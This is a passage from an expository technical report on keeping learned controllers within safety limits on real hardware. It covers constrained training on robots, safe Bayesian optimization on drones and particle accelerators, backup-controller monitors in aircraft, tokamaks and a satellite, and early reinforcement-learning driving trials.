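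The team set p_i to 1 for knee and body collisions and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits, including torque, it raised p_i from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the policy could explore early on and face stricter enforcement later. When the team treated every constraint as hard, the robot didn't learn to walk. Even the "hard" constraints are graded, though, because the full penalty applies only when a violation matches or exceeds the recent maximum.

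In simulation on flat ground, policies trained this way exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method. The team then transferred policies to a real Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. Cameras in the laboratory tracked the robot's position, and the software looked up the height of the nearby ground on a map of the course. At an unfamiliar site, the robot would have to detect obstacles itself.

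Solo-12's lower-level software also gave it some protection. The policy chose joint positions 50 times a second, and a controller running 10,000 times a second turned them into torques. The team kept this controller's stiffness low so that the legs would absorb impacts. The principle is the same as in SERL's arm, but here the aim was to protect the robot from impacts with the ground.

### A humanoid with both kinds of protection

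Muraccioli and colleagues tested constrained training and a barrier filter together on a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. They trained its walking policy with CaT, then ran the robot for about a minute with the policy alone and about a minute with each of two versions of the filter added. One version minimized the change to the motor torques, and the other minimized the change to the resulting acceleration.

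| Violations per second on the real robot | Policy alone | Filter (smallest torque change) | Filter (smallest acceleration change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

A policy trained with torque limits still broke them about nine times a second on the real robot, compared with three in simulation. This is good evidence that constrained training alone doesn't guarantee that a real robot will stay within its limits. Part of the problem was an inaccurate model of the robot. The manufacturer's model had the weight wrong by more than 8 kg, or over 10%, and the team's corrected version was still imperfect.

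The better version of the filter reduced violations by 92%, but almost all of the improvement was in torque, an action constraint. Joint speed, an observation constraint, is especially hard to control when a foot hits the ground. One version reduced speed violations by about a quarter, and the other had more than the policy alone. The policy had not trained with a speed limit, so adding one during training might have helped.

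### Obeying the limits and falling anyway

Because of the risk to the robot, Muraccioli and colleagues tested more aggressive walking only in simulation. Each run ended when the robot fell or broke a safety limit, or after 60 seconds. With a fast walking command on flat ground, the robot lasted a median of 2.6 seconds under the policy alone, and the runs ended because it exceeded joint limits or parts of its body collided. With the filter, it lasted about 3 seconds and broke no limits, but every run ended in a fall.

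The filter probably didn't improve the robot's balance. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue after breaking limits, the robot stayed upright for about as long as it did with the filter. The filter may still have prevented joint damage, but a fall could also damage the robot or injure someone nearby.

On uneven ground, sometimes no command satisfied all of the filter's limits at once. The team tried two fallbacks. One slowed every joint, and the other temporarily let the policy's commands through with only the torque capped. Neither significantly changed how long the robot stayed up. BCOOLER also sometimes had no permitted command, but a chiller plant can return to its old rules while someone resolves the conflict, whereas a robot in the middle of a step has to put its foot down within a fraction of a second.

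Slowing all the joints is reasonable for an arm, but for a walking robot it may only make the fall gentler. Chane-Sane and colleagues mention another approach, in which researchers train a *recovery policy* together with the walking policy to handle safety violations. Such a policy could make the robot take a quick step to regain its balance, which neither of the H1's fallbacks was designed to do. It would have to take over while a step can still prevent the fall.

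## Can a controller be tuned on live hardware without breaking its limits?

Engineers have used *safe Bayesian optimization* to tune controllers on a small drone and two particle accelerators while breaking few limits, although the method's mathematical guarantee rarely holds in practice. The method keeps an existing controller and adjusts a few numbers in it, such as how strongly the controller reacts to an error, rather than learning a whole policy. Tuning two numbers may take only 30 trials, few enough to run on the real machine, whereas Kim and colleagues needed 1.6 billion simulated time steps to train each walking policy.

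Ordinary *Bayesian optimization* searches for the best setting when only a few tests are practical. It updates a statistical model after each test and uses the model to choose the next setting. It often picks settings far from any it has tried, because those tests provide the most information, but on live hardware such a setting may be unstable. Safe Bayesian optimization tests only settings that the model predicts are safe. It needs one safe setting to start from, which is easy to provide if a controller already runs the equipment.

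### Predictions with error bars

The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, the method Loon used to correct its wind forecasts. For any setting a, it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ:

$$\mu(a)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_\omega^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad \sigma^2(a)=k(a,a)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_\omega^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The vector y holds the scores measured so far, and σ_ω² is the variance of the measurement noise. The *kernel* k(a, a′) is the engineer's assumption about how closely the scores of two settings are related. The vector **k** holds the kernel values between the new setting and each tested one, the matrix **K** holds those between the tested settings, and **I** is the identity matrix. σ is small near a tested setting, but far from all tested settings it returns to the value the engineer initially assumed.

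SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known safe algorithm. In the simplest version of its rule, the software may try a setting only if

$$\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a)\ \ge\ J_{\min}$$

J_min is the lowest acceptable score, and β sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Among the settings that pass, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best and those whose test results might show that more settings are safe. It then tests the one with the most uncertain score.

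This invented example has one gain, a threshold of 0, a β of 2 and no measurement noise. Before any tests, every gain has a predicted score of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so its pessimistic estimate is −10 and the rule forbids it. The kernel sets the correlation at 0.9 between neighboring gains, 0.81 between gains two steps apart, and so on. With this kernel, predictions outside the tested range depend only on the nearest test. If that test scored y and its gain has correlation ρ with the new one, the new gain's predicted score is ρy and its standard deviation is 5√(1 − ρ²).

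The engineers know that a gain of 5 is safe, and it scores 6. For a gain of 6, the prediction is 5.4 and the standard deviation 2.18, so the pessimistic estimate is about 1.0 and the software may try it. The table shows the pessimistic estimates after each test:

| Gain | After gain 5 scores 6 | After gain 6 scores 8 | After gain 8 scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | tested | tested |
| 7 | −1.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
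| 8 | −2.5 | 0.6 | tested |
| 9 | −3.6 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

Because a gain of 6 scored well, SafeOpt can now test 7 or 8. It tries 8, where its estimate is less certain. The score there is poor, so 9 stays off limits and SafeOpt moves on to gains below 5.

All of this depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation between neighboring gains were actually 0.7, a correct model would have given a pessimistic estimate of −2.9 for a gain of 6 after the first test, and the software would have stayed at its starting point.

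### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) describe the first use of this approach on a real robot. They tuned two gains in the controller that positions a Parrot AR.Drone along one horizontal direction. One gain multiplies the distance from the target, and the other multiplies the speed. In each test the drone had to move one meter, and the software scored the next five seconds for accuracy and effort.

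The software could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. It began with a stable but poor controller. The threshold was meant to be slightly below that controller's score, because otherwise no neighboring setting could qualify. (Taken literally, the published formula puts the threshold slightly above it, which looks like a slip.)

In 30 tests, the software never tried a pair of gains that scored below the threshold, and the final pair gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with a pair that makes the drone unstable. The result is impressive for two and a half minutes of scored flight, but it comes from one published laboratory run.

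The safety limit was also a limit on the score, on the assumption that an unstable drone scores badly. That works for this task, but a controller can score well on average while briefly tilting too far. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by the same three researchers, extends the method to handle separate constraints, modeling each with its own Gaussian process.

SafeOpt can't reach a safe region if unsafe settings separate it from the one where the search began. If gains of 11 to 13 were also safe, and better than anything below 9, the search in the example would never reach them. *GoSafe* (2021) lets the software test settings it can't yet certify as safe, with a backup setting that takes over, if needed, while it can still recover the machine. On a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from the end of a rotating arm, the method found a second safe region. Sukhija, Turchetta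 and colleagues then developed GoSafeOpt (2023) for more complex systems and demonstrated it on a robot arm.

### Proton beams and X-rays

Particle accelerators suit this method because operators already retune them often, and simulations are rarely accurate enough to tune them in advance. The main danger is *beam loss*, in which particles stray from the beam and hit the equipment around it, which can damage the equipment and make it radioactive. The proton accelerator HIPA, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, has interlocks that stop the beam when a loss signal gets too high. Restarting takes time, so a tuning method that keeps triggering the interlocks is of little use even if nothing breaks.

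Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the magnets that focus HIPA's beam at an early stage. They aimed to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals while keeping 224 signals within limits. The constrained signals were mostly currents and temperatures in the collimators (blocks that trim the beam) and readings from loss monitors. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, they used the warning level as the limit.

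The quadrotor software compared every combination on a grid of 100 values per gain. With 16 magnets, such a grid would have 10³² points. The accelerator software therefore explored a small region around the best setting so far, then searched along one promising line. Another version adjusted one magnet at a time. Some versions also limited each move to 10% of the permitted range.

The team compared these methods with three that ignore the limits. Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES are standard search algorithms, and the other was Bayesian optimization without constraints. In the low-power tests, the team deliberately detuned the magnets first:

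| Method | Low power, 5 magnets | Full power, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, along a promising line | No violations reported | Two runs without an interlock |
| Safe, one magnet at a time | No violations reported | Interlock, stopped after 110 steps |
| Bayesian optimization without constraints | Interlock at step 19 | – |
| Nelder–Mead | Over the limit at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 | – |
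| CMA-ES | Over the limit at step 12, no interlock | Interlock, stopped after 50 steps |

The safe methods clearly did better, but one of the three safe runs at full power still triggered an interlock. Kirschner and colleagues suggest two explanations. For the full-power tests, they had combined all 224 signals into one constraint by taking the largest at each setting. That maximum has kinks wherever a different signal becomes the largest, and a model designed for smooth changes may predict it badly. They had also left no safety margin, so noise in a signal close to its limit could have triggered the interlock. For the low-power tests, they had kept the software 10% below each limit.

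The confidence factor, β, was another weak point. The team set it to 1, the same moderate weight on uncertainty that BCOOLER used in the Trane trials.

An interlock also keeps some data from reaching the model. HIPA's protection system stopped the beam before the software could record the violation, so the model didn't get the reading that would have corrected it most.

The limit on step size saved time. After a large change, HIPA's feedback systems need a while to settle before the software can take a measurement, and tuning without the limit took about 1.5 times as long. In the low-power tests, the safe methods and CMA-ES all reduced the loss score to about 0.1. At full power there was less to gain, because operators had already tuned the machine well. Kirschner and colleagues report that their preferred method matched or beat both CMA-ES and the loss level human operators achieve.

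They also tested the method on SwissFEL, an accelerator at the same institute that produces X-ray pulses. The software adjusted target positions for the beam to make the pulses more intense. (The text gives 10 of these positions, but a figure caption says 24.) The constraint combined readings from 16 loss monitors. All three algorithms, including CMA-ES, reached a similar intensity, and the team observed no losses. Since CMA-ES had no constraint, the test showed that the method works on a second machine but not that it prevents violations there.

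Smaller steps also made the pulse intensity at SwissFEL drop less often during the search, which matters when operators tune the machine while scientists are using the X-rays.

### Learning before the session or during it

RL can also tune an accelerator. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023), Kaiser and colleagues compared a policy trained with RL with Bayesian optimization, both in simulation and on ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg. The task was to tune the beam in a section with five magnets, using a camera image of the beam on a screen. They also tested Nelder–Mead and random search.

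RL and Bayesian optimization differ mainly in when they learn. RL learns a strategy for choosing the next setting before tuning begins, while Bayesian optimization learns about the machine as it tunes. RL can therefore make its worst mistakes in a simulator, if a good one exists. Building that simulator may be worth the effort for a machine that operators tune every day, but Bayesian optimization is probably less work for a one-time adjustment.

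Researchers have tried RL on several other accelerators. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, cites studies on accelerators at CERN and on FERMI, an Italian X-ray laser. But some recent work is still in simulation, including *Optimisation of the accelerator control by reinforcement learning* (2025), which the survey also cites.

### A guarantee with an unknown number in it

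SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it will never try an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the proof doesn't cover the way people use the algorithm. It requires the true score to stay within β standard deviations of the prediction, for every setting and after every test. One valid choice of β is:

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}\right)\right)}$$

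Here δ is the acceptable probability of failure, R bounds how noisy the measurements are, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. B is an upper bound on the true score function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is by the standards of the chosen kernel. The problem is that Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out such a bound from what engineers know about a real machine.

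Every earlier implementation of SafeOpt appears to have skipped the calculation and used a hand-picked β, such as 2 for the quadrotor, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for an early version of GoSafeOpt. A β of 2 can satisfy the formula only if B is below 2. Users can't find a good β by trial and error on live hardware, because a bad value could cause the violations they are trying to avoid.

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens with 100 artificial score functions, each with a norm of 10, running the algorithm 10,000 times on each:

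| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs in which the search never started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |

With the correct B, the algorithm was safe, but in almost a third of the runs it was too cautious to leave its starting point. Doubling B as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

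These rates don't carry over to real machines. The functions had only one variable, and the team set the threshold so that a sizable part of the range was unsafe. A well-chosen kernel on a well-behaved machine could do much better. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately assumed that small changes in the gains could make a large difference, which makes the search more cautious. But a single clean run proves little, because about 96% of the simulated runs with a β of 2 were clean even though the guarantee did not apply.

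Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine's behavior violates the algorithm's assumptions. They recommend plotting the predicted safe range after the first test and asking someone who knows the machine whether it looks right. This is a sensible check for one magnet at a time, but a dangerous combination of settings for 16 magnets is much harder to spot.

### The slope limit and what it costs

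Fiedler and colleagues propose a repair called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It uses two numbers instead: L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings (the *Lipschitz constant*), and E, the largest possible measurement error. After a test at x scores y, the software may try x′ if

$$y-E-L\,\lvert x-x'\rvert\ \ge\ J_{\min}$$

In the example with the gains, suppose the score can change by at most 3 per step and the error is at most 1. After gain 5 scores 6, the worst possible score at gain 6 is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the software may try it. The worst possible score at gain 7 is −1, so the software may not try that yet. Once gain 6 scores 8, the software may try gains 7 and 8, as it could under SafeOpt.

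If L and E are correct, the software will never try an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to test next, but errors in it can only slow the search. In the same simulations, LoSBO had no violations and failed to start in only 0.02% of runs. Its final settings reached 91% of the possible improvement over the threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct B.

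The comparison favors LoSBO somewhat, because the team calculated L from the true function and added 10%. On a real machine, somebody has to supply L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from the physics or from an accurate simulation. An engineer can at least judge whether a maximum slope is plausible, which is hard to do for a norm. But if L comes from a simulation, the method still depends on the simulator that safe Bayesian optimization was supposed to make unnecessary.

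L also has to cover the steepest part of the whole range. A drone's score may change slowly over most gains and then drop sharply where the controller becomes unstable. An L large enough for that drop makes the software take tiny steps everywhere else. In the example, an L of 6 would keep it from leaving gain 5 at all. LoSBO also hasn't been proven to explore enough to find the best safe setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't explore enough in some unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

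Other new methods also require someone to choose a Lipschitz constant. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents an algorithm designed to need less computation than SafeOpt, and tests it on a real robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Its developers set the constant to 1.75.

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) have since extended LoSBO's approach to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a full-size self-driving test vehicle. After each lap of a track, the software chose the next settings. The controller improved, and the team reports that the car never left the track or broke any other safety constraint. They say an earlier project that used safe Bayesian optimization on a race car tuned only one parameter and still had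 some violations.

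## When does a backup controller take over, and has it worked?

A backup controller has to take over while it can still keep the equipment safe, which may be well before anything looks wrong. The dogfights and satellite experiments described below required no emergency takeovers. This is encouraging about the learned controllers, but it means those trials barely tested the backups. In the most direct test so far, a human pilot tried to break the limits.

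### A controller, a backup and a monitor

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the equipment. A backup controller may perform less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A monitor checks the first controller's commands, switches to the backup if a command could lead to unsafe behavior, and can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

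*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one form of *run-time assurance*, a family of methods that also includes safety filters. The advantage is that engineers can verify the backup and the monitor once, then retrain the policy without repeating that work.

### The last moment to brake

The monitor must switch to the backup before a violation, while the backup can still prevent one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The *recoverable set* contains only the admissible states from which the backup can keep the system's state admissible from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because the car hasn't hit anything,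 but it isn't recoverable because no backup can prevent the crash.

For a car that brakes in a straight line, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance:

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes respond, and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 10 m before the brakes respond and another 40 m while stopping. The monitor therefore has to act before the gap to the wall falls to 50 m.

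The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 m between checks, so the monitor should brake at 52 m. If the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that interval, the threshold rises to about 53.4 m.

These distances are right only if the model of the brakes is accurate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 90 m. A monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² would start braking 52 m from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 14 m/s.

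Most machines have no such simple formula. Engineers can calculate a recoverable set in advance, but for complex systems they often have to settle for a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the present state in every control cycle. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate the margin this way:

$$h_I(x)=\min\Bigl\{h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

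Starting from state x, the backup would bring the system to state φ_b(θ, x) after θ seconds. The function h measures the distance to the nearest limit. The function h_b measures how far the state after T seconds lies inside a region where the backup is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. If h_I is zero or more, the backup can still recover the system. For the car, this means it can brake to a standstill while staying clear of the wall.

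Simulating further ahead enlarges the set of states the monitor can accept, but makes the predictions more sensitive to noise and model errors. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks instead of verifying the backup in advance, so engineers can use backups that are hard to verify, such as MPC or even another neural network. If a check takes too long, such a system uses a stored sequence of commands it has already found safe, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

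### Why switching is difficult

A monitor must trigger the backup controller early enough to prevent an accident, but if it acts too early, users may switch it off. On F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To handle this trade-off, the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

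To find an acceptable moment for Auto GCAS to take over, researchers had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they decided that a takeover counts as free of nuisance if it happens less than 1.5 seconds before it is too late to pull up without scraping the ground. A larger margin would protect better against errors in the terrain map, but would interrupt more low flying.

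*Repeated switching* can occur at the edge of the recoverable set, when the backup moves the system to safety and the learned controller immediately drives it back to the edge. This can wear out actuators. An *unlatched* monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the danger condition clears. A *latched* monitor waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. In the Trane trials, a person had to approve the AI's return after operators had switched it off. Auto GCAS holds its maneuver until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Waiting reduces repeated switching, but the equipment runs longer on the less efficient backup.

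The backup may also start from a state in which it has never been tested. Even a conventional controller with years of good results may have run only in conditions that its own commands produced, and a learned policy may run the same machine colder, faster or closer to a limit. Google's cooling system moves to a neutral state during failover, which presumably helps. Engineers can also record the states a policy visits and test the backup from each of them in a simulator.

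If the backup is a person, the delay in the braking example is that person's reaction time. Someone who takes two seconds to notice and brake needs 80 m to stop instead of 50 m. Safety drivers in self-driving cars have the same problem. Sometimes the person can't react at all. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

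### Blending instead of switching

A sudden switch can also jolt the machine and anyone in it. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by mixing the two controllers' commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{main}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The main controller has nearly full control when the margin h_I is large, and the backup has full control when the margin reaches zero. β sets how abruptly control shifts. With a β of 2, the backup's share is 14% at a margin of 1 and 82% at a margin of 0.1.

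A backup-control method called Guardrails was tested in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight software. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and deliberately pushed against limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup maneuver was a level 180° turn. Guardrails kept the aircraft out of the forbidden airspace and within its altitude limits, sometimes while flying at the boundary for long periods.

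The aircraft bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The measured g-force also exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the g-force command, which is an action constraint, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues write that Guardrails satisfied the constraints in all tests, but for g-force this is true only of the commands.

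A hostile human pilot is a demanding test, perhaps harder than a learned agent that has no reason to seek out the limits. But a learned agent may issue rapid or unusual commands that a person wouldn't, and these flights did not test the safety system with a learned agent. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a related safety filter around a controller trained with RL, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

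### Learned agents in a fighter jet

Learned agents had already flown the real aircraft. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its partners made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The Air Force describes the software as machine learning agents, a broader term than RL. The flights culminated in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

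Two pilots stayed aboard during the dogfights, according to Defense One (2024). They could disengage the AI independently, but AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That statement doesn't necessarily cover all 21 flights. The aircraft also has an automatic "safety trip" system, which AFRL credits with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. An agent could trip this system without a pilot touching the switch, so the pilots' record doesn't show how often the agents approached a limit.

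Reports since then have the same gap. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights, but not the number of pilot takeovers or safety trips. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a safety pilot is aboard all such test flights, which makes them supervised trials. A parallel program in April 2026 tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't report how well the rules worked.

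### Handovers in fusion experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a learned policy had controlled the coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller first formed the plasma, then handed control to the policy at a preset time.

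Handing the plasma to the policy is much easier than handing it back to a backup in an emergency. Engineers choose when the policy takes over and can train it on the states in which it will receive the plasma. An emergency could leave little time to switch, because a plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. A successful experiment shows that the policy controlled the plasma, but not that a backup could have saved it if the policy had failed.

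At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, Seo and colleagues (2024) used RL to avoid tearing instabilities, which disturb the magnetic field and can make the plasma collapse. The policy had supervisory control, choosing the heating power and the plasma's shape. The conventional controller carried out those choices and was not a backup for the policy.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up to the TCV work, acknowledges that RL still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback. It reports improved accuracy and new experiments on TCV. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists five tokamaks on which RL has controlled the magnetic field, including TCV and DIII-D. Researchers have also used RL on TCV to design ramp-downs, which bring a discharge to a controlled end. This use is closer to a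 backup, because a ramp-down is the nearest tokamak equivalent of braking to a standstill.

As a tokamak plasma forms, it first touches a solid surface called a limiter, then changes to a shape that directs its exhaust elsewhere. Conventional systems also need a handover at that point, from one control law to another. The 2026 work instead trains one policy to manage the whole transition, which removes that handover but gives a single policy more ways to fail. So far, the team has produced this controller only for offline use.

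### A satellite that could safely do nothing

In late 2025, a learned policy controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained the policy entirely in simulation. It sent commands once a second to three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by speeding up or slowing down.

The flight software capped the speed and torque of each wheel. A separate monitor called the Safety Cage would disable the policy if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second about any axis. To leave a buffer below that limit, the reward in the final round of training penalized turning faster than 10° per second.

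InnoCube's Safety Cage would put the satellite in an idle state rather than switch to its conventional controller. It would stop sending commands to the actuators, turn the wheels off after a while, and wait for an operator to reset the system. This is a good backup for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles, but idling would be less safe for a car on a highway or an aircraft.

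Even idling has a risk, because a wheel that stops transfers its spin to the satellite. The limits on wheel speed reduce this risk. Based on the published moments of inertia, a wheel stopping from its 1,500 rpm limit would turn a stationary satellite at about 12° per second. The wheel for the long axis has a lower limit of 700 rpm, but because the satellite turns much more easily about that axis, it would turn at about 24° per second, slightly over the Safety Cage's limit.

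No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. The satellite was in contact with the ground during the first experiment, but later ones ran unsupervised for up to 15 minutes, so the onboard software had to provide protection. Djebko and colleagues describe at least 16 maneuvers by the learned controller, which is a small sample. Even if one maneuver in six caused a shutdown on average, the chance of seeing none in 16 would be about 5%.

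The policy coped with faults that its simulator had left out, including wheels that ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. In two series of tests, it turned the satellite to within 1° of the target in all 13 maneuvers, as measured by the satellite's gyroscopes. The conventional controller managed this in five of 13, but its designers had tuned it for a mission that could tolerate errors of 17° or more. Djebko and colleagues plan longer experiments in which the policy also controls the satellite's electromagnets.

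### How reliable is the monitor?

Aviation guidance allows engineers to run an unproven function under a proven monitor, an approach called run-time assurance. The standards organization ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), numbered F3269, to help applicants show aviation authorities that run-time assurance kept complex software acceptably safe. Its replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft more generally and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers establish during development that the function itself is safe.

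Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 edition to learned components. A learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor is supposed to prevent this from affecting safety. Developers must therefore show that the monitor and backup are reliable, rather than the learned component. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, these parts must meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment requires. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and backup both run correctly in every control cycle.

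The strictest reliability category in commercial aviation allows about one failure per billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of flying. Engineers can't demonstrate that with test flights alone, so they also need proofs, analysis and careful development.

Auto GCAS has much better field evidence, including the 2016 rescue, than the monitors in the learned-control trials. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98%. If that means it works 98% of the time when needed, it is an excellent addition to a trained pilot, but it would not be enough to make an unreliable learned pilot safe. If a learned pilot made a potentially fatal error once every 1,000 hours and the monitor missed 2% of those errors, there would be a crash every 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times the rate that the strictest category allows. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some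 confidence in the main controller.

The monitor and the controller can also fail together if they share sensors. A faulty navigation system could make Auto GCAS pull an inverted aircraft into the ground, so Auto GCAS checks the subsystems it depends on and won't act if one has failed. A human pilot can then fly without it, but an aircraft that relied on it to keep a learned controller safe would need another backup.

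## How much has reinforcement learning driven cars on public roads?

In the best-documented case, RL policies controlled the speed of cars on a Tennessee highway for a week in 2022 while people steered. A car can also learn by trial and error as it drives, which the British company Wayve tried on a private road in 2018. Or a company can train a driving model mostly by having it imitate people, then refine it with RL before putting it in a car. This last approach is probably the most relevant to today's self-driving cars, but it is also the hardest to assess from outside the company.

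### Fifteen minutes on a private road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how Wayve taught a two-seat Renault Twizy to follow a lane. The policy received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a speed setpoint, which a conventional controller tracked.

The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Speed summed over an attempt gives distance, so the policy learned to drive as far as possible before the driver intervened. The driver, who was also the backup controller, judged whether the car was keeping its lane well, so nobody had to define that in a formula. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 22 steps ahead counted about a tenth as much as an immediate one. That short horizon is enough for staying in a lane at 10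 km/h or less.

The route was 250 m long, and a car that only drove straight needed 11 interventions to complete it. In the best run, the policy completed the route without intervention after 11 training attempts and 15 minutes. That version first compressed each image into a short list of numbers. A version that learned from raw images took 37 minutes and still needed one intervention. The published training distance for the best run is 195.5 m. If that is the total, more than 50 m of the route was new to the car during the test.

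The 15 minutes don't include the team's earlier work tuning the algorithm's settings in a simulator. The team also had to choose the random exploration with the safety driver in mind, because large, sudden swerves would have been more useful for training but harder for the driver to anticipate.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal weakens as the car improves. A car that drives straight on this road needs an intervention every 23 m. At an average of 30 km/h, a car that needs one every 10,000 km would drive nonstop for two weeks between interventions. They also point out that a policy rewarded this way may avoid difficult maneuvers, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

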